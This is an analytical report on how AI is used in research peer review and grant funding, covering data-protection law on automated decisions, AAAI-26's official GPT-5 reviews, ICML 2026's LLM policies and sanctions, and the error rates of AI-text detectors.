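At present, UKRI designs the review process but largely leaves the outcome to the academics who review applications and sit on panels. Thelwall and colleagues argue that replacing reviewers with AI would move responsibility for the decision from those academics to the funder, which would have to monitor the system for bias. They add that if the model were commercial, the company's political priorities could influence funding for sensitive subjects such as gender identity. A funder cannot take meaningful responsibility for that influence unless it tests for it.

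### Data-protection law in Britain and the EU

The NEH grantees needed a lawsuit to find out how officials had used ChatGPT. In Europe, data-protection law may give rejected applicants a cheaper way to ask how AI was used.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article as a list of situations in which such decisions are allowed.

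Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026, several months before CRANE's call. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by computer alone. The tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records or political opinions.

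In return, organisations must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision. The Act leaves that phrase fairly open, though ministers can clarify it by regulation. An official who only decides to reject the lowest-scoring half has not considered any particular applicant, so it is difficult to see how that could count as meaningful involvement in each rejection.

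### When a score is itself a decision

An organisation could try to avoid such rules by having a machine produce a score and a human sign the decision. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this in 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given someone a poor score, and a bank had then refused them a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

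The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could get an explanation from neither organisation, since the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have to explain it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells scores to research funders. If panels almost always followed the scores, the company might owe applicants an explanation even though it never awarded or refused a grant.

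A second case, C-203/22, dealt with what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the court ruled that the customer was entitled to know, in a form they could understand, the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how different personal data would have changed the outcome might be.

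Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court ruled that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, instead of simply refusing access. The authority or court then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Austria therefore could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

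These rulings came after Britain left the EU, so they do not bind British courts, though judges may take them into account. British law still gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions.

A funder that uses an LLM could give at least part of the explanation the court described. It can disclose its own instructions to the model, and it can run the proposal again with a different track record to see whether the score changes. The funder probably doesn't know how the provider trained the model, so it cannot disclose that, but neither step requires this information. The results would show an applicant whether their career history had counted against them, though not why the model rated their research question uninteresting.

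### Whether a grant decision counts

Neither the British Act nor the GDPR mentions research grants, so an applicant to CRANE would have to show that the general rules apply. First, the decision must have used personal data. CRANE asked applicants for details of their track record, which clearly qualify if the AI read them. The proposal itself may qualify too. In the *Nowak* case of 2017, which still carries weight in British law, the EU court held that a trainee accountant's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were personal data.

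The applicant would also have to show that no human was meaningfully involved. The reported facts strongly suggest this, since AI removed the applications before anyone read them.

The hardest point is whether the rejection had a significant enough effect. Nobody has a legal right to a CRANE grant, and the money would have gone to the applicant's university. For a professor with several other grants, losing a nine-month pilot project may be little more than a disappointment. But CRANE allowed early-career researchers to request their own salaries, and for someone whose contract was about to end, rejection could mean losing their job. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a significant automated decision, which is a close comparison. The Austrian case went ahead over a €10 phone contract, although the EU court did not have to decide whether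 that was significant enough.

An early-career applicant who had asked for a salary would therefore have a reasonable argument, and most other applicants would have a weaker one. If the rules do apply, the warning in June that CRANE "may" use AI was probably not enough. An applicant in September could not have learned from it that AI had decided their case, or how to contest the result. The promised reassessment would give everyone human intervention if people carry it out, but the safeguards should have been in place before the first rejection.

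British universities fall under the Freedom of Information Act, so anyone can also ask Oxford for the model's name, its instructions and the number of applications it rejected. The university might withhold some of this to protect commercial interests, but it would normally have to show that the public interest in secrecy was stronger, and the requester could appeal to the Information Commissioner.

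## Official AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference

AAAI used AI much more cautiously at its 2026 conference than CRANE did, which let AI reject proposals that nobody had read. Every AAAI paper that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that their system reviewed all 22,977 papers in under a day, for less than $1 each. King and Worthington call it the largest deployment of AI review to date.

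The pilot is probably the strongest case for official use of AI in peer review. Authors knew that a model had written the review and who had commissioned it. AAAI ran the same system on every paper, and OpenAI agreed not to keep the submissions or train on them.

### Where the AI review fitted in

AAAI reviews papers in two phases. In the first, which began on 12 August 2025, two human reviewers reviewed and rated each paper, and the AI system added a review without ratings. A senior programme committee member then recommended which papers in their batch to reject or promote, and an area chair made a further recommendation. Papers that reached the second phase got additional human reviewers. Their authors then had a week in October to reply, and the reviewers discussed each paper before the final decision.

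Under AAAI's instructions to reviewers, ordinary reviewers saw the AI review only when the authors did, either when the paper was rejected in the first phase or when the reply period opened in the second. That was sensible, because reviewers had to form their own opinion first. Senior members and area chairs, however, could read the AI review as soon as it existed, possibly before either human report had arrived.

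### From a PDF to a review

The system first converted each PDF into plain text with the equations and tables marked up. In early tests, the model had misread mathematical notation and table layouts when it worked from the PDF alone, so the team gave it both versions. OpenAI's GPT-5 then went through the paper in five stages:

- **Story:** the problem, the gap in earlier work that the paper claims to fill, and whether the evidence supports its main claim.
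- **Presentation:** how clear and well organised the paper is.
- **Evaluations:** the datasets, measures, statistics and comparisons with other methods.
- **Correctness:** the equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables.
- **Significance:** how the paper compares with closely related published work.

Each stage received the instructions and results of the earlier ones. When checking evaluations and correctness, the model could run Python code, so it could test a formula with actual numbers. When assessing significance, it could search the web, which was necessary because its training data ended in September 2024, almost a year before the review began. The team told it to ignore preprints and other work that had not been peer reviewed, so it might have treated a paper that repeated a recent preprint as new.

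GPT-5 next combined its findings into a draft with a fixed structure, including references and lists of strengths and weaknesses. It checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims and factual problems, then wrote the final version.

This design deals with some of the usual complaints about AI reviews. Biswas and colleagues ran 100 of the reviews, containing 1,356 citations, through a commercial tool that detects invented references. The tool marked two citations as fake and eight as uncertain, but the team found that all ten works existed. The only mistake was the wrong venue in one citation. That is a very good result, though a real reference can still be irrelevant to the point it is cited for.

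### What people checked

When AAAI (2025) announced the pilot, it promised that "human experts will review all LLM-generated content". Before releasing the reviews, the team put about 30 percent of the papers, roughly 6,900, through the five stages and inspected the output, then continued with the rest. The study has 13 authors, so they presumably looked at only samples.

After the system had finished, a second OpenAI model, o4-mini, screened every review for offensive language, signs of bias, clues to the authors' identities and missing sections. It also checked for ethical concerns about the paper itself. People then read the flagged reviews and found several papers that revealed who had written them, and a few with possible problems such as software licence breaches.

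But o4-mini was not given the papers, so it could catch an insulting review but could not check whether a criticism was true. If GPT-5 had misread a table and missed the mistake when rereading its draft, the error would most likely have reached the senior committee member. AAAI's promise therefore depended on those members checking each AI review against the paper. There were five days between the deadline for first-phase reviews and the deadline for their recommendations.

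### What participants thought

Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about an AI review and 3,825 about a human one. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the review on a scale from −2 to 2, and the team compared the averages on nine criteria.

Respondents rated AI reviews better on six of the nine criteria. The biggest lead, 0.67 points, was for identifying technical errors. AI reviews also led on raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61), improving the presentation (0.54) and research design (0.49), and being thorough (0.48). On the other three criteria, respondents thought AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), to contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and to make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

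The study's abstract says that participants preferred AI reviews for "technical accuracy". That is misleading, because respondents thought the AI reviews found more errors in papers but also made more errors of their own. Those mistakes matter a lot to an author whose correct proof is marked wrong.

Overall, 53.9 percent of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2 percent did not. Among committee members, 46.6 percent agreed that the AI had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4 percent agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Among authors, 34.4 percent agreed that it had raised important points that the human reviews left out, and 37.6 percent disagreed.

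In 320 written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Nitpicking and excessive length came next. Biswas and colleagues point out that the length should be easy to fix. Poor judgement of importance is more serious, because a conference has to choose among thousands of technically sound papers.

### How far to trust the survey

Participation was voluntary, and Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may not be typical. People with strong opinions for or against AI had more reason to respond. Authors rated only 575 AI reviews, covering at most 2.5 percent of the papers.

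The pooled averages also combine ratings from authors and committee members in different proportions. Authors supplied 65 percent of the ratings of human reviews but only 29 percent of the ratings of AI reviews. Authors may well mark all reviews more harshly than committee members do, which would by itself lower the human average. The team also analysed the two groups separately and found that the differences were larger among authors.

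Authors may also have resented the human reviews for their scores. A human reviewer could recommend rejection, whereas the AI offered only criticism and advice. But authors rated the AI reviews as more thorough whether their papers were accepted or rejected, so disappointment can't be the whole explanation. However, everyone knew which review was the AI's, and some human reviewers may have used AI to write parts of their own reviews. Verma notes that the study does not cover such use.

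The people who built the system also designed the survey and wrote the study. Ethics boards at three universities looked at the survey, but their job is to protect participants. The board at the University of Texas at Austin decided that the research was exempt from full review, according to the university's *Study Details* (2025). To their credit, Biswas and colleagues report plenty of unflattering results, but somebody without a stake in the system should repeat the work.

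Li likes the study's scale but adds that AAAI did not require authors to answer the AI review point by point, so the survey can't show how they would feel about a long list of minor criticisms if they had to respond to every one. Li also cites a study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness.

### Finding planted errors

The team also built a test with known answers, because opinions about a review don't establish whether it is right. They had GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, insert faults one at a time into the source files of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, which produced 783 altered papers. A fault might be a missing comparison with a rival method or a misinterpretation of the data. The full system and a simpler version that used a single prompt each reviewed every altered paper, and an LLM judged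 whether each review had identified the planted fault.

Two people then looked at a random sample of 35 faults to decide whether a reviewer ought to mention them.

| Type of fault | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by the full system | Faults both people thought worth raising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
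| Correctness | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 43% | 64% | 22 of 35 |

The five-stage design clearly helped, as the full system caught about 500 of the 783 faults and the single prompt caught about 336. An organiser who simply pastes papers into a chatbot should therefore not expect AAAI's results. The LLM judge seems reliable, since two people who checked 40 of its decisions agreed with all but one.

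The absolute figures are harder to interpret. For more than a third of the sampled faults, at least one of the two checkers did not think the fault worth raising, so the system may have been right to leave some of them out. The stage dedicated to significance caught 53 percent of the faults in that category, but the final review included only 45 percent because some of what the model had noticed was left out. The original papers were also already public, so a model with web search might have found the unaltered versions.

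The test has no human reviewers for comparison, so it does not show whether 64 percent is better or worse than a person would manage. It also counts the faults a review catches without penalising false alarms, so a review that listed fifty doubtful objections would probably score well, even though nitpicking was one of the main complaints in the survey. GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, so a newer system would probably catch more faults, but it could also raise more false alarms.

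### Who answers for a wrong review

AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) includes the question of who is responsible when an AI-assisted review is "wrong or harmful". AAAI answered that humans make all the decisions and that senior committee members must exclude harmful content. This answer covers harmful reviews but doesn't make anyone responsible for reviews that are merely wrong. The FAQ also includes the question of who is accountable for the content of reviews, and AAAI again answered that humans are responsible for decisions.

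AAAI holds human reviewers to a much stricter rule. They are "fully responsible for the entire content of their reviews" and may use tools to improve the wording but not to generate the content. A reviewer who submitted GPT-5's objections as their own would have broken this rule, yet AAAI submitted GPT-5's objections officially without requiring any named person to take responsibility for them.

The AI review gave no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer. These are real safeguards, and AAAI could cite them to argue that the review was only advice. Leaving out scores also avoided the leniency that Verma found in GPT-5's ratings. However, a list of weaknesses can lead to a paper's rejection even without a score.

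Suppose two human reviewers disagree about a paper in the first phase, and the AI review includes the objection that a key proof fails. The senior committee member relies on that objection, sides with the more critical reviewer and recommends rejection. AAAI instructed senior members to use all available information, including the AI review, but did not ask them to verify an objection before relying on it. The member is accountable for the recommendation but cannot defend the reason for it unless they have read the proof. Stoyanov and Ilieva's condition is meant to rule out this situation.

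If a paper was rejected in the first phase, its author would first see the AI's objection together with the rejection. Only authors whose papers reached the second phase could reply. Their replies would not change the AI review, but the human reviewers could take them into account, and authors could report a serious problem privately to senior members. AAAI's chairs could also regenerate or remove a faulty AI review, although by then a paper rejected in the first phase was already out. Authors rejected in the first phase could not answer the human reviews either, so the AI did not create this problem, but it added another review that they could not answer.

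### Did the AI reviews change decisions?

Only 13.8 percent of committee respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6 percent said it had not. That share of the 22,977 papers would be about 3,200, so the result seems only partly reassuring.

The figure is also weak evidence about the people with the most influence. Of the 1,434 committee responses about AI reviews, 1,305 came from ordinary reviewers, who saw the AI review late, and 129 came from the senior members and area chairs who made the recommendations. Even a perfect response rate would not have settled how much influence the AI reviews had, because people can be poor judges of what influenced them, and every paper had an AI review, so there was no comparison group.

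AAAI also used AI to summarise the reviewers' points of agreement and disagreement at the end of the discussion, though this use has attracted less attention. Only senior members and area chairs could read the summaries. If a summary left out a reviewer's best argument for accepting a paper, the author would never find out and so could not object. The survey had no question about these summaries, although they reached the decision-makers just before the final recommendation.

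### OpenAI's part

OpenAI sponsored the conference and donated the use of its models. The reviews cost under $1 a paper and less than $23,000 in total, which Biswas and colleagues say would be a small fraction of the conference's budget. AAAI could evidently have paid for them itself. It could probably also move the work to another company's model, though it would have to replace OpenAI's code and search tools and retest everything.

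The sponsorship matters more for interpreting the results. OpenAI's models wrote and screened the reviews, planted the errors in the test papers and sorted the survey's written comments into themes. The donated credits paid for the evaluation as well as the reviews. The study's favourable findings are useful publicity for OpenAI, which has an interest in selling its models to other conferences and publishers.

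The pilot also had a personal connection to OpenAI. The study's acknowledgements credit Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, with the idea for the pilot and with liaising with OpenAI to secure the sponsorship. AAAI's *Conference Organizers* lists him as a programme co-chair of the previous year's conference, so he knew its workload at first hand. He had also sat on OpenAI's board since August 2024 (OpenAI, 2024), which the acknowledgements don't mention, and the OpenAI Foundation still listed him as chair of its safety committee in September 2026.

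Nothing suggests that this affected any review. AAAI had disclosed the sponsorship in its FAQ, Kolter's appointment was public, and several AAAI committees, including its ethics committee, oversaw the pilot. A one-sentence declaration in the study would still have been worthwhile, since journals routinely ask authors to declare ties to sponsors.

A related conflict of interest could affect individual papers. Researchers at an AI conference often compare commercial models or report their failures, so GPT-5 must have reviewed some papers about OpenAI's products and those of its competitors. The published list of what o4-mini screened for mentions bias by gender and geography "or other factors", but does not name commercial interest. AAAI could test for commercial bias at little expense by swapping company names in a few papers and rerunning the reviews.

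### Could an outsider reproduce a review?

During the review period, authors knew only that AAAI was using a "large frontier AI model from OpenAI". Biswas and colleagues named GPT-5 in April 2026, months after the final decisions. They also published its settings, the tools available at each stage and a short description of every prompt. This is far more information than CRANE's applicants received, and enough for another conference to build something similar.

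The published information is not enough to reproduce a particular review, because the team withheld the exact prompts. It did so to prevent authors from tailoring papers to them or hiding instructions to the model in the text. That is a reasonable worry while the system is in use. Once AAAI has replaced a year's prompts, it could publish the old ones, although they might still help people guess the new ones.

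Even with the prompts, a second run might produce a different review, because the model's output varies and web search results change. AAAI said in its FAQ that it had tested the system by running the same paper several times. The study gives no results from those tests, so an author whose paper supposedly contains a fatal flaw cannot tell from the study whether the model would find that flaw every time or one time in five.

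AAAI does have an audit trail, since the system saved logs and the output of every stage. The organisers could use it to trace an objection back to the stage that produced it. OpenAI agreed to keep no copies of the papers or the reviews, which protects confidentiality but leaves AAAI with the only record. Neither the FAQ nor the study describes a way for authors to request the records for their own paper.

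AAAI also promised to report the total financial cost and an estimate of the environmental impact. The study gives the cost only as less than $1 per paper and does not estimate the environmental impact.

### What AAAI did next

AAAI decided to continue the pilot at its 2027 conference with a revised system. In the call for papers, AAAI describes the AI review as "non-decisional" and says that it will have no formal role, except that reviewers can see it after submitting their own reports, and the people who oversee them can see it too. AAAI will also continue the AI summaries of discussions. Authors who hide instructions to the AI in their papers may face penalties from rejection to a ban of several years.

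The main gap in the first pilot remains. Under the 2027 rules, AAAI (2026) again rejects papers with sufficiently negative first-phase reviews "without any opportunity for author feedback". Letting those authors flag one factual error in the AI review before the rejection became final would take senior members some time, but it would give all authors at least one chance to correct the AI review.

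The pilot has not reduced anyone's workload so far. AAAI added the AI review to the human ones, so it still had to recruit about 28,000 people, and they had an extra document to read for each paper. The evidence from AAAI-26 does not show that a future conference could safely drop a human reviewer to save time, because every paper in the pilot had at least two human reviewers.

Other conferences have varied the design. EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, planned an experiment for 2026 in which authors choose whether to receive an AI review and the reviews do not influence decisions. EMNLP's *Call for Main Conference Papers* says that it will use either open-weight models on its own computers or closed models whose providers keep no data. Running open-weight models itself would make the conference less dependent on an AI company.

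The machine learning conference NeurIPS went further towards a proper trial, with Biswas as principal investigator. It randomly assigns consenting reviewers to work without AI, with an AI assistant, or with an assistant and structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which group each came from. This should give better evidence about how AI affects human reviewers, but it won't show whether an official AI review influences the people who decide on papers. AAAI could test this by withholding the AI review from them for a random half of the papers and comparing the results.

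## Reviewers' use of AI at ICML 2026: two policies, an experiment and sanctions

Reviews that people write with LLMs on their own accounts carry no label, unlike the AI reviews at AAAI. ICML tried to regulate this private use in 2026. It offered authors and reviewers a choice of two policies and randomised some assignments to see whether the policy made a difference. It also rejected 497 papers after catching reviewers who had used LLMs despite agreeing not to.

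### The two policies

In 2025, ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs altogether. Its conservative policy for 2026 kept that ban, except for tools such as spell checkers and web search that may contain an LLM.

The permissive policy let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper, find related work and polish their own text. They could give the LLM the paper if the service did not train on it and limited how long it kept the data. They could not ask the LLM to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or draft the review. ICML suggested that reviewers read the paper with the LLM's help, then write down their overall judgement and three main reasons for it without the LLM, and only then use it to polish the wording. A reviewer who worked this way would have their own reasons to give an editor. Both policies held reviewers fully responsible for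 everything in their reviews.

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), the conference's organisers, explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* why they did not choose a single rule. They had surveyed reviewers from the year before, and of the 74 who answered, about 40 percent strongly preferred a ban and about 30 percent strongly preferred the permissive policy. The survey was small, but it was enough to show that either rule would annoy many volunteers.

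Authors insisted on the ban for 29.4 percent of main-track papers and accepted either policy for the rest. Anyone who insisted on the ban for their own paper had to be willing to review under it. Among reviewers, 16.2 percent preferred the ban, 33.9 percent preferred the permissive policy and 49.9 percent were happy with either. ICML did not assign the ban to any reviewer who preferred the permissive policy, so the reviewers who later broke the ban had all said they could accept it.

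Authors who accepted either policy could get some reviewers working under one policy and some under the other, and ICML did not tell them which policy each reviewer followed. They had consented to some use of AI but could not tell which of their reviews it had affected.

### The experiment

Kim and colleagues, who included all four programme chairs, ran two randomised comparisons. The first covered the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy. They moved a random tenth of these papers to reviewers who all worked under the ban and left the rest under the permissive policy.

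| Average result | Moved to the ban | Stayed permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of review (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Only the difference in length, about 7 percent, is clearly more than chance. Area chairs rated reviews of papers under the permissive policy 0.08 higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but half of that advantage disappeared once the team adjusted for length. The rest may not mean much either, because the team cites an earlier experiment in which people gave higher ratings to reviews padded with useless text.

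In the second comparison, reviewers who were happy with either policy were randomly assigned, 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. The analysis used 940 papers with at least one review from each group, so differences between papers could not affect the result. The average scores differed by 0.002 points. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 200 characters longer, and area chairs rated the two groups equally.

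These are good experiments, and they make it unlikely that the choice of policy had a large effect on average. They are less precise about acceptance rates, where the true difference could be from about 2 percentage points in one direction to 3 in the other, given 1,686 papers in the smaller group. The comparison was also diluted because papers that stayed permissive had many reviewers who were under the ban. Permissive reviewers wrote roughly 34,000 reviews, by a rough calculation only about 60 percent of the reviews those papers received. Kim and colleagues checked for this by sorting papers by how many of their reviewers were under each policy, and found similar results.

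Individual verdicts can also change while the average stays the same. If one reviewer's LLM invented a flaw that got a good paper rejected, and another's gave praise that got a bad paper accepted, the acceptance rate would not change, but the rejected author would still have a complaint.

### Why this is not a test of AI use

The experiment randomised the rule that reviewers were supposed to follow, and many did not follow it, so the table does not show that AI makes no difference to peer review. In the anonymous survey, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban admitted that they had used an LLM, and 36.5 percent of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one use that it explicitly prohibited. In all, 91.5 percent of reviewers under the permissive policy had used an LLM.

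Even if every reviewer had followed the rules, the experiment could not have shown what happens when an LLM decides whether a paper is good, which is the main concern. Neither policy allowed reviewers to delegate that judgement, so at best the experiment compared reviewing without an LLM to reviewing with one that explained papers and polished reviews.

The size of the effect that the experiment could have missed depends on how much the policies changed behaviour. Suppose that the policy affected scores only through AI use. Then:

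**effect of AI use = effect of policy ÷ difference in AI use between the groups**

Among the randomised reviewers, the data rule out an average effect of policy on scores larger than about 0.07 points. If AI use differed between the policies by 69 percentage points, as the survey suggests, the largest plausible effect of AI use itself is 0.07 divided by 0.69, or about 0.1 points. But the survey included reviewers who had chosen the permissive policy because they wanted to use LLMs, so it probably exaggerates the difference among the randomised reviewers, who were happy with either policy. With a smaller difference in use, the largest plausible effect would be greater than 0.1 points.

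The team also ran samples of reviews through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Among the randomised reviewers, Pangram classified 48.2 percent of reviews under the ban as human-written and 35.4 percent under the permissive policy, a difference of only 13 percentage points. Dividing 0.07 points by 0.13 gives more than half a point on a six-point scale, an effect that could easily decide a borderline paper. Pangram tends to miss light polishing, so the 13 points mostly reflect heavier use, which seems most likely to change a verdict, and the experiment provides little evidence about it.

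ICML gave area chairs no specific guidance on LLMs. Of the 160 who answered the survey, 75 had used one, most often to polish their writing or to combine the views of several reviewers. A few used it to identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses. An author who had insisted on the ban might therefore still have had an area chair who worked from an LLM's summary of the reviews. The experiment did not vary area chairs' use of LLMs.

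### Whether reviewers stand behind their reviews

The survey also gave some indication of whether ICML's rule on responsibility worked. Of the reviewers who had used an LLM, 83.7 percent said they had checked its output "very" or "extremely" carefully, and 82.6 percent said they stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews.

The remaining 17.4 percent, or about 114 people, would hesitate to defend some of what they had submitted under their own names. ICML's rule established who was to blame for a review, but it did not ensure that this person could answer an author's questions. Kim and colleagues did not ask the same question of reviewers who had avoided LLMs. Some of them might also have hesitated, since plenty of people have submitted reviews late at night that they would not want to defend in detail.

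Most users said the LLM had not changed their sense of owning the review. About 20 percent felt more ownership and 11 percent felt less. One respondent said they did not "completely own" their review, and another thought the LLM may have influenced them to change their final judgement. Reviewers who had avoided LLMs often cited the same concern, but their most common reason, given by 61.7 percent, was that they were following the policy.

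Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or doubtful uses often blamed their workload, or said they didn't know where the line was. Their confusion is understandable. Among permissive reviewers, 40.7 percent had used an LLM to check technical correctness, which the policy did not explicitly address. Finding an error in a proof is surely part of judging a paper, but a reviewer can check what the LLM found. And 22.8 percent had used one to expand their notes into full text, which could mean anything from tidying up detailed criticism to inventing several paragraphs from a one-word note.

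These figures come from 1,486 people, under 8 percent of those eligible. ICML's top-rated reviewers were overrepresented, but adjusting for this barely changed the rates of rule-breaking. The real rates are probably higher, because the survey left out reviewers whom ICML had caught breaking the ban, and people who break reviewing rules may well be less likely to answer surveys.

Reviewers mostly used ChatGPT, followed by Claude and Gemini, usually through ordinary subscriptions, so the conference had no record of that use. The organisers had conceded in advance that they could not realistically enforce the requirement to use a service that protects confidentiality. Some respondents suggested that conferences should provide an approved LLM and log its use. An area chair could then at least consult the log when an author disputes a review.

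### The sanctions

In March 2026 ICML announced that it had detected LLM use in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers under the ban. It had built a method to detect some of the reviews produced by giving the submitted paper to an LLM, and a person checked every flagged review. The organisers calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that the method had wrongly flagged any review under the ban.

ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions, because their "reciprocal reviewers" had broken the ban. Every submission had to have a reciprocal reviewer, one of its authors nominated to review other people's papers in return.

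In their announcement, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues originally attributed all 497 papers to 506 reciprocal reviewers. A correction on 26 March reduced the number of reviewers to 398. Agarwal and colleagues say the other 108 people they caught were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission. Kim and colleagues also give 398, so 398 is the better figure.

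The organisers deleted the reviews in question. They also removed 51 reviewers from the pool, along with all their reviews, because more than half of each person's reviews broke the policy. Affected authors thus got a remedy that few people in the earlier cases received, since the organisers removed the suspect review before the decision and an area chair could look for a replacement.

Agarwal and colleagues said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions. The 506 people were punished for breaking an agreement, and some of their reviews may have been good. A reviewer who wrote two lazy lines unaided broke no rule about LLMs, though ICML had separate penalties for low-quality reviews. Those penalties require someone to decide that a review is bad, which is much harder to prove than a broken agreement.

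The method also missed most of the violations. ICML had roughly 11,000 reviewers under the ban. If 22.5 percent of those it did not catch had used an LLM, it missed about 2,400 violators, nearly five times as many as it caught. Agarwal and colleagues expected to find only some of the most careless cases. A reviewer who had rewritten the LLM's output in their own words would probably have escaped detection, even if the entire judgement came from the LLM.

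### The co-authors

The hardest question about the sanctions is what ICML owed to the other authors of the 497 rejected papers. ICML's submissions had 76,159 authors, so the average paper had at least three. If the rejected papers were typical, they had roughly a thousand co-authors who may have done nothing wrong. Losing a paper at a leading conference is serious for a doctoral student hoping to graduate.

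ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned that a reviewer's misconduct could lead to the rejection of all their papers, "regardless of the merit of the submission". The actual penalty was milder, because it applied only to papers for which the offender was the nominated reciprocal reviewer. The people who submitted such a paper had nominated that reviewer, and they were asking others to review their work properly. A conference also has few other penalties. It doesn't employ its reviewers, and someone who never wanted to review would hardly mind being excluded from reviewing next year.

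The organisers had given a further reason for collective penalties when submissions opened. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues urged the leaders of research groups to be vigilant, because they could lose all their papers over abuse they knew nothing about. This makes sense for abuse in a paper, which every author can read before submission, but much less sense for abuse in a review. Reviewers must keep their assigned papers confidential, and ICML showed each reviewer's policy only to that reviewer. A co-author could have reminded a colleague of the rules but had no legitimate way to check whether the colleague followed them.

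Bovens allows for holding any member of an organisation to account on behalf of the rest, but members normally have some control over what the organisation does. Co-authors had almost no such control here. ICML could instead have barred the offenders from submitting papers for a year or two. This would still hurt people who planned to write with them, but they could find other collaborators, whereas co-authors on a finished paper could not. ICML may also give the names of people who violate its ethical standards to other conferences and journals that ask, which puts the consequences on the person responsible.

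### Asking a commercial detector who wrote a review

ICML's penalties did not rely on a general AI-text detector. Kim and colleagues ran one, Pangram, on samples of reviews, but only for research. They estimate that people wrote 52.2 percent of the reviews of papers under the ban and 37.0 percent of the reviews of papers under the permissive policy. Pangram classified the rest as AI-generated or mixed.

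If the first figure is right, nearly half the reviews written under a total ban involved AI, more than twice the share of reviewers who admitted using it. One possible explanation is that Pangram wrongly flags human writing. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested this on reviews from 2017 and earlier, before ChatGPT existed, and Pangram flagged none of them as AI-generated or mixed. Some of those reviews may have been in Pangram's training data, and reviewers in 2026 may have picked up phrases from the AI text they read. Even so, errors seem unlikely to explain most of the gap, and the survey probably missed a lot of rule-breaking.

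Saha and colleagues then had LLMs write new reviews or polish the old ones. Pangram recognised 98.3 percent of the fully AI-generated reviews. It classified about three-quarters of the polished reviews as human but labelled 3.1 percent as fully AI-generated, although a person had supplied every judgement in them. GPTZero, a rival commercial detector, mislabelled 3.4 percent of the polished reviews in the same way.

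A reviewer's risk of being falsely accused also depended on which LLM had polished the review. Pangram wrongly labelled 0.5 percent of the reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5 percent of those polished by Qwen 3. Of two reviewers who followed the same rule, the one who used Qwen 3 would therefore be eleven times as likely to face an accusation as the one who used GPT-5.

Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences cannot currently enforce a rule that lets reviewers use AI only to polish their reviews. ICML's organisers had expected this problem when they wrote the permissive policy. Detectors are more useful under a total ban, where any sign of AI suggests a violation, though they would still miss many polished reviews.

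Kim and colleagues used Pangram to compare groups, which limits the damage from such errors. Mistakes that affect both groups equally mostly cancel out, and nobody lost a paper because of a label. But when the same label is used against one person, it includes no reason that the accused reviewer could answer, and the company keeps its model private. People can check whether a citation is fake by looking for the publication, but they can check Pangram's label only by reading the review and deciding whether it sounds like AI, which is a poor basis for punishing anyone.

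### How many innocent people a detector accuses

At a large conference, a detector with a low error rate can still wrongly flag many reviews. If a conference received 80,000 reviews and all of them followed the rules, a detector that wrongly flags 0.5 percent of such reviews would flag 400.

In practice, some reviews would break the rules, and the share of false accusations depends heavily on how many do. The table assumes that the detector catches 98 percent of violations.

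| Reviews that break the rules | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 784 | 396 | 34% |
| 5% | 3,920 | 380 | 9% |
| 20% | 15,680 | 320 | 2% |

The organisers would not know which row of the table applied. If AI use is rare, a third of the people they accuse could be innocent. If it is common, most accusations would be right, but 320 would still be wrong, and under rules like ICML's, several co-authors might lose a paper over each wrong accusation.

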